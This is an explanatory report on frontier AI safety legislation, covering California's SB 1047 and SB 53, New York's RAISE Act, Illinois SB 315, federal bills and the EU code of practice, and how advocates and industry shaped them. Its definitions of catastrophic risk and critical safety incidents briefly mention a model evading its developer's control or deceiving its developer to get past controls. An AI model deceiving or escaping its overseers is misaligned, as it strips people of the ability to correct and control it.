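# Expert advocacy and the legal safety duties of frontier AI developers

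## Frontier models, safety protocols and how a bill becomes law

Frontier AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to plan for severe dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California enacted the first in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and by December 2026 several federal versions were before Congress. AI researchers and advocacy groups helped write many of these bills and pressed legislators to pass them. Trade associations, AI companies, other researchers and some legislators opposed the bills or tried to change them. Some opponents think the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. Others would accept only a duty to disclose, or want one national rule instead of many state ones. Some advocates consider disclosure far too weak and want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Most of these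 disputes took place in the United States. The European Union regulates the same models through a single statute, the AI Act.

### What counts as a frontier model

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A statute needs a more precise definition because developers have to know whether it covers them. New York and Illinois largely adopted California's definitions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

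California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A chess program is therefore not a frontier model, however much computing power was used to train it.

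A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) Training a model takes a vast number of these operations. Computers run text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and reduce the error by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months if they never idled. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*.

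Legal thresholds for frontier models count training compute rather than capabilities mostly because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, whereas a developer plans and pays for its computing in advance. SB 53 therefore covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, though the relation is loose. Under a test based on revenue alone, a new company with rich investors and no sales could train a frontier model and have no duties under the law. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* makes this point about an early federal draft, and adds that a compute threshold applies from the day a developer crosses it, while a revenue test has to wait for the end of the financial year.

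California defines a "frontier developer" by compute. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has heavier duties. The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (*California SB 53*, 2025, Emerging Technology Observatory copy).

Very few organisations meet the threshold in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), put the number at "roughly five frontier labs". The American companies with the most advanced models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. All three have a financial stake in what these laws contain.

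### Inside a safety and security protocol

A safety and security protocol is a developer's written plan for testing a model for severe dangers, reducing them and protecting the model from theft. Earlier versions of SB 53 used roughly that name, and the final law calls the plan a "frontier AI framework". Developers had made such commitments voluntarily for years before any statute required them, and Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn them into public accountability. The law lists the subjects a large developer's plan must cover and requires the developer to publish and follow it, but lets the developer decide how safe is safe enough.

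The plan starts by naming the dangers. SB 53 confines itself to "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
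- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The committee's version of the definition requires both a certain number of casualties and certain kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the two side by side, as if either were enough.

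Next the developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a danger becomes real. For biological weapons, the threshold might be that a model can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through steps that normally need a specialist. SB 53 allows several tiers of threshold for one danger. It helps to write the thresholds down before testing, because a company with a finished model and a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to raise them.

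Staff or outside evaluators then test the model by trying to elicit the dangerous ability, and they compare the results with the threshold. SB 53 requires the plan to describe how the developer uses third parties for this testing.

If the model reaches a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. Others protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, so the same plan should cover both refusals and the computer security of unreleased models.

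SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its assessment results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Internal use matters because staff may work with a powerful model well before the public sees it. The developer's plan must cover the risk that such a model gets round the company's own oversight. In California the developer makes the release decision itself, whereas under a licensing system a public authority would have to approve the model first. With each new model, the developer publishes a report summarising its risk assessments.

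Finally, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term is narrower than it sounds, because three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model each qualify only if they result in death or injury, so a model that escaped its developer's control and injured no one would not count as a loss-of-control incident. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which can be harm to property alone because the definition of that risk includes damage above $1 billion. The fourth category requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its own developer to get past controls, outside a test designed to provoke this,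 in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must review its plan at least once a year. If it changes the plan materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows its protocol and the law. Illinois was the first state to require one, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. However, a developer with a weak protocol can pass such an audit by following it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, tried to address this by adding a second kind of check. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill requires large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. The very largest must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess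 whether the protocol and safeguards are adequate. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than compliance.

### Where outsiders can change a bill

Outsiders have the most room to shape a bill while it is being drafted, before anyone has a text to defend. In California an outside group can propose a bill, find a legislator to carry it and work for its passage. Californians call that group the bill's sponsor and the legislator its author. SB 53's author was Senator Scott Wiener, and the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53*, lists three organisations under the heading "source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. In New York and in Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator. Route Fifty, in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), names Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member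 Alex Bores as sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. The term can confuse readers even on California bills, because the bill tracker LegiScan lists the legislators behind SB 53 under "sponsors".

Congress can spend months drafting a bill partly in public. Three House members published an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November 2026, and one of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Senate's talks that autumn were less open. Stan reported in September that the negotiators had published no text, though one of Reuters' sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks.

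Committee hearings come next. Witnesses testify, and in California committee staff write an analysis that records who supports and opposes the bill. Groups can take a position called "oppose unless amended", which means they will drop their opposition if the bill is changed in the ways they request. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, took that position on SB 53. Two other industry groups opposed it outright, while Anthropic supported it. Congressional committees amend and vote on a bill at a session called a markup.

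Opponents of SB 53 won most of their concessions through amendments. The committee's staff listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns", which included removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators amended the bill on September 5, 2025, and the committee heard it on September 11, so an organisation without someone in Sacramento that week had little chance to respond. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. On September 13 the Senate, which had passed an earlier version 37–0, accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's record *CA SB53* (2025) shows.

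After a bill passes, the governor signs or vetoes it. A veto can lead to another round of expert advice. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, he asked for an approach based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and convened a working group to develop one. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations.

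New York's governor has a third option. She can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as "chapter amendments". *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (WAMC, 2025) describes them as changes that win her signature. They can be small corrections, but for the RAISE Act they were close to a new bill. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that both houses passed the act on June 12, 2025, but that it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December. The most important negotiation came after the June vote. According to Route Fifty, Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, the two sides reached an apparent stalemate, and legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut. She signed the original text on December 19, when everyone knew that another would replace it. The replacement, S 8828,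 became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

### Text, testimony and campaigns

"Experts backed the bill" can mean, among other things, that they supplied its text, as SB 53's sponsors did. Companies also supply text for bills. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) criticised the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

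Experts also testify to legislators about what current models can do, what tests have found and what remains unknown. SB 53's findings cite both the working group's report and testimony from legislative hearings as grounds for concern about catastrophic risk.

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They demanded that the government set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that federal law not preempt, or displace, stronger state rules. The letter also contains factual claims, such as that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity", but its purpose is to get votes.

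The same people often do more than one of these jobs. Encode, for example, sponsored SB 53 and signed the Senate letter. It still helps to know which job an expert is doing at a given moment, because readers can judge a proposed definition from its text, whoever wrote it. A claim about what models can do needs evidence, however many people sign a letter making it.

### The main bills by date

None of the federal proposals below had become law by December 4, 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) surveyed them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

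- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53.
- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, subject to the agreed amendments.
- **June 4, 2026:** Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), reported on the draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
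- **July 6, 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315.
- **July 2026:** Trahan's office published its summary of the FRONTIER Act.
- **July 23, 2026:** Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, announced in the office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
- **September 23, 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
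- **November 19, 2026:** Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the outline of the SAFE AI Act.
- **Early December 2026:** A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act joined a revised FRONTIER Act in Congress.

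## How experts and their opponents shaped the main laws

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained stricter duties than any of the three state laws that followed it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each kept some of those duties and left out others. In California and New York, the largest cuts came late, after a bill had cleared a committee or a whole legislature and only a few people could still block it.

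### What SB 1047 required

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) sponsored SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener's office also advertised the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth".

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to include a way of testing for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical,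 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies of the model that the developer controlled. This mattered for open-weight models, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. The bill did not require anyone to build in a remote off switch.

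Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. No official had to approve a release in advance, so this was not licensing. The developer judged the risk, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court.

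Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year from January 2026, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

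The bill capped the main penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The August 2024 amendments

The bill demanded more of developers two months earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June version required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors and charge fees. Courts could have ordered developers to delete dangerous models. AI developers and cloud companies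 would also have had to publish uniform prices, a requirement with no obvious connection to catastrophic risk.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed this version. The committee's staff thought the requirements "not onerous", and the committee made the bill stricter by adding third-party audits from 2028.

Wiener's amendments of August 15 softened SB 1047. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that lawmakers accepted proposals from Anthropic and others after criticism from the start-up investor Y Combinator and a number of AI start-ups. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the sponsors' account in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He credited conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, but rarely said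 which of them had asked for a particular change. He did so for the pricing rule, which Wiener removed after both start-ups and larger companies had criticised it.

The most important change in wording was from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The old phrase could be read as a promise about how the model would turn out. Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases, where a court considers whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have. Wiener also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and dropped the Frontier Model Division. As a concession to open-source developers, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model would have no duties.

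A few amendments made the bill stricter. The June version required developers only to send their protocols and audit reports to the new division, while the August version required them to publish both, with redactions. State rules for auditors became binding, and the first audit was moved up from 2028 to 2026, but developers no longer needed an accredited auditor's certificate before release.

### Anthropic's requests and the final text

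Anthropic's role is unusually easy to check because it put its requests in writing before legislators amended the bill. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. It wanted developers to write and publish protocols, and the state to let them decide the contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

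Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. It wrote that its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and that applying the policy to a product launch for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily prescribe the wrong tests. Anthropic was also lobbying over its own legal duties, and a rule based on the quality of developers' protocols suited a company that considered itself a pioneer of such protocols.

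These were its main requests and what became of them:

- Abolish the Frontier Model Division. Wiener did so, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency and enlarged the board that oversaw them from five members to nine.
- Let courts consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding whether it took reasonable care. The final text included this.
- Remove the pricing rule and the references to perjury. Both went.
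- Before any harm occurs, enforce only the duty to have a protocol, the ban on false statements about it, and the law on imminent catastrophic risks. Anthropic got part of this. Penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop any violation.
- Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater. The bill adopted the dollar figure without the percentage.
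- Drop the identity checks on customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model. They stayed.
- Extend the incident deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It stayed at 72 hours.
- Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol, and leave contractors out. The final text kept contractors in. It also protected employees who warned of an unreasonable risk of critical harm when their employer had broken no law.
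- Delete the catch-all for other grave harms. It stayed.

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and did not ask him to sign. The comparison above supports the description "halfway", because Anthropic got most of what it wanted on the new regulator and on penalties, and very little on whistleblowers, cloud customers or incident deadlines.

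The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28. The Senate agreed the next day, 29 to 9, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Senate had passed the earlier version 32 to 1, so opposition grew despite the concessions. Newsom then vetoed the bill, objecting in part that it regulated models by their size and cost.

### SB 53: from protocols with audits to protocols without them

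Wiener tried again in 2025 with a much narrower bill, SB 53. By early March, it contained whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) called these two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047. The duty to have a protocol returned to the bill that summer, after Newsom's working group published its report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project.

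The July 8 version of SB 53 required a developer above the compute threshold to publish its protocol and its assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. The developer also had to report how much access outside testers had before a release, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for going ahead, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden a release that posed an unreasonable risk.

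In mid-July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this version both stricter and narrower. It added annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The committee had also added audits to SB 1047 a year earlier. To protect start-ups, it limited this version to companies with revenue above $100 million. It did not bring back the shutdown duty, and a developer would only have to disclose whether it could shut down a model under its control.

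By September 5 the bill no longer required audits, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both changes as concessions to opponents, along with an increase in the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

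Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so SB 53 does not protect outside auditors or the contractors a developer hires to attack a model and find its weaknesses. Because these people are among the most likely to find a serious problem, this cut may matter more than its brief mention in the staff's list suggests.

Other changes reduced what the public and the state would learn. The July text made any theft of a model's weights a reportable incident, but the September text covered only thefts that led to death or injury. Large developers no longer had to publish assessments of internal use. They would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they chose. The Attorney General also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and California's Department of Technology would instead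 make recommendations to the legislature each year.

By contrast, the September text broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The staff's list doesn't show who asked for each cut, so it is hard to tell. The joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet explains some of the cuts, but presumably someone else wanted the higher revenue threshold. The three groups complained that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and quoting the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. Raising the threshold to $500 million made that problem worse by exempting more companies from the heavier duties.

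The governor's office may have helped shape SB 53. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The announcement contains no details of those refinements.

The trade associations also failed to get several changes. They had asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for more flexibility in incident reports when the facts were still unclear. They wanted to remove the duty to justify redactions, and argued that existing employment law already protected whistleblowers. They considered even the reduced penalty excessive for what might be a "paperwork error".

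### The duties now in force in California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not need a protocol, and its report on each new model is much shorter, covering details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Large developers must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for warnings, and update them monthly on the investigation of any warning they give.

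SB 53's strongest duty requires a large developer to follow its own protocol. If the developer breaks a promise in that protocol, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the violation. The duty therefore requires little of a developer whose protocol promises little. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener emphasised in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release that urged Newsom to sign.

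On many points the law resembles Anthropic's letter of July 2024 more than SB 1047 did. It lets developers decide what their protocols contain and gives them 15 days to report most incidents. It creates no new regulator, requires no identity checks on cloud customers, and gives contractors no whistleblower protection. The resemblance does not prove that the letter caused these results, since the trade associations and the veto also pushed the law in this direction.

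The main omission from SB 53 is the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August letter, the company had warned that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. Anthropic still supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did, so the bill would have placed little new burden on Anthropic.

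Several academics supported the bill too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. The working group's three leaders were more restrained. They had not endorsed any particular bill in their report, and in their statement at the signing they called SB 53 a move towards the principles they had recommended.

### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's rewrite

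Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly in March 2025, modeling it on SB 1047. His draft required a protocol, annual third-party audits, whistleblower protections that covered contractors, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach 5 percent of a developer's compute costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The draft also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation.

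The amended version that the legislature passed in June kept the bar on unsafe release, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms. It still covered distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million. Fixed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones replaced the percentages, according to IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same sums for a $100 million training run, the cost threshold in both bills. Fixed penalties do not rise with the cost of training, so the largest developers had less to fear from them.

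IAPP's account of the June text mentions annual safety reviews by developers but no outside audit, so the audit in Bores's draft had probably been dropped by then. The California committee's comparison of SB 53 with the RAISE Act lists whistleblower protections for employees and contractors in the act, but it is a poor guide to the text that passed, because its footnote links to print A of the Assembly bill and the legislature passed print B.

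Encode supported the bill in New York, as it had in California. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislative leaders that no developer could foresee every harmful use of its product. It expected the protocols to create "layers of busy work" and thought companies might stop offering advanced models in New York. These objections had little effect in June, when the Senate vote was nearly unanimous, but they were more likely to sway Governor Hochul.

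In December she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it. Her compromise with Bores adopted much of the California law.

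In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. In a press release, the Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors complained of "ferocious opposition" from lobbyists and venture capitalists who had spent millions. The release celebrates the sponsors' own success, so it is not neutral evidence of how much the lobbying achieved.

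The bar on unsafe release did not survive. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, the bill that Hochul signed in December, had put its duties in a new article 44-B of the state's general business law. The amending statute, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that article with one containing transparency requirements like California's. In its statement of intent, the legislature observes that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", which is much weaker than forbidding a release. The sponsors did not mention a release bar when they listed the ways their law went beyond California's.

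Legislators introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, and the second chamber passed them on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York kept some useful differences from California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law, and developers will pay for it through fees. The office can make detailed rules, so the duties could become more specific without another vote of the legislature. Developers must also describe their protocols "in detail".

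New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline is only a partial win for the sponsors because it now covers fewer events than in Bores's original draft. That draft counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as a safety incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Assembly's version of the amendments uses California's definition, which leaves out a theft that injures no one.

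Accounts of the new penalties differ on repeat violations. The bill tracker BillTrack50 gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the sponsors also announced $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports a cap of $1 million per violation. In either account, the maximum for a first violation is a tenth of what the legislature approved in June 2025.

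The table compares the main California and New York texts. "None listed" means that the accounts cited above mention no such duty.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE, March 2025 draft | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, as amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocol | Required before training; reasonable care | Published and followed; developer chooses the safety standard | Published with redactions | Required before release | Published and followed; described in detail |
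| Outside audit | Annual from 2026 | None | Annual | None listed | None listed |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors | None listed | None listed |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | 5%, then 15%, of compute costs | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

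### Illinois brings back the audit

In July 2026, Illinois SB 315 introduced an audit duty that California's legislators had cut from SB 53 the previous September. Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53's audits would have begun two years later.

Choosing 2028 partly addresses the worry about a shortage of qualified auditors, since it gives firms more than a year after the signing to hire staff and develop methods. The audit also makes California's basic approach easier to enforce. Under SB 53, the Attorney General has to find out that a developer has broken its protocol, but the developer holds most of the evidence. An auditor with access to internal records might find violations that no employee reports. A duty to be audited is still far less restrictive than SB 1047's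 bar on release.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that developers may use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

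Experts had a more direct role in Europe than in the United States. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent specialists, including Bengio, to chair the working groups, and the chairs wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, revising each after comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. American experts and sponsors could supply wording, but a legislator decided what went into the bill and a governor could demand changes at the end. The European chairs did not need a legislature to approve each draft, but they did need companies to sign, which gave industry leverage.

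Most of the leading American developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is a little surprising because that chapter contains the duties closest to those American companies had fought in SB 1047.

The code is more specific than SB 53 in several ways. A developer must adopt a safety framework before it puts a model on the European market. The framework defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The developer also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, which gives the authorities some warning. Companies also agree to run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, such as when training compute reaches a certain level. The code covers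 harmful manipulation of people as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Its reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault.

The Act itself also covers models trained with less computation. By default, it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and regulators can consider other evidence, such as a model's abilities and number of users. However, developers submit their European safety plans privately to a government agency, as Wiener's office pointed out while promoting SB 53, whereas California requires less detail but makes developers publish it.

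By mid-2026 the European rules were still unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that had no frontier developer of their own, and found that none outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The paper also cites the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays have weakened the AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile.

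Researchers also disagree about whether the code will change what companies do outside Europe. One argument reviewed by Schwab and colleagues is that signatories would follow the code everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a different version for each market would be expensive. The opposing argument is that a company can sell the same model worldwide while giving European authorities full documentation and other countries the minimum. Incident reporting already differs by jurisdiction. SB 53's duties depend on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which have no direct counterparts in the European rules, so a developer may have to assess the same event twice under two definitions.

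## The case for legal safety duties

Supporters of SB 1047 set out most of their argument in the summer of 2024, and supporters of later bills have reused much of it. On August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, asked Newsom and the leaders of both houses to back the bill. The other two signatories were Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published their own statement of support, which Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quotes. Broken into steps, the argument goes like this:

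1. The most capable models may soon help someone cause mass harm, or cause it themselves.
2. The harm could come before anyone can prove that it will.
3. Competition rewards developers for cutting safety work.
4. Voluntary commitments bind no one.
5. Developers are able to test for dangerous abilities and install safeguards.
6. So the law should require them to do it.

### Harm before proof

The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they considered the risks "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary and thought some could emerge within years. The employees wrote only that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". While his bill awaited Hochul's decision, Bores went further in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, citing experiments with chatbots and pathogens, among other evidence, as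 signs that the danger had already arrived.

Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, answered that nobody had claimed otherwise, since the bill's purpose was to prevent the first such case. He suggested that requiring evidence of past harm would also prevent legislators from regulating bioengineering. He conceded that the bill would be pointless to anyone certain that such harm is impossible. But most people in the field talk in probabilities, such as 10 percent over ten years, and waiting for proof would mean accepting that risk in the meantime.

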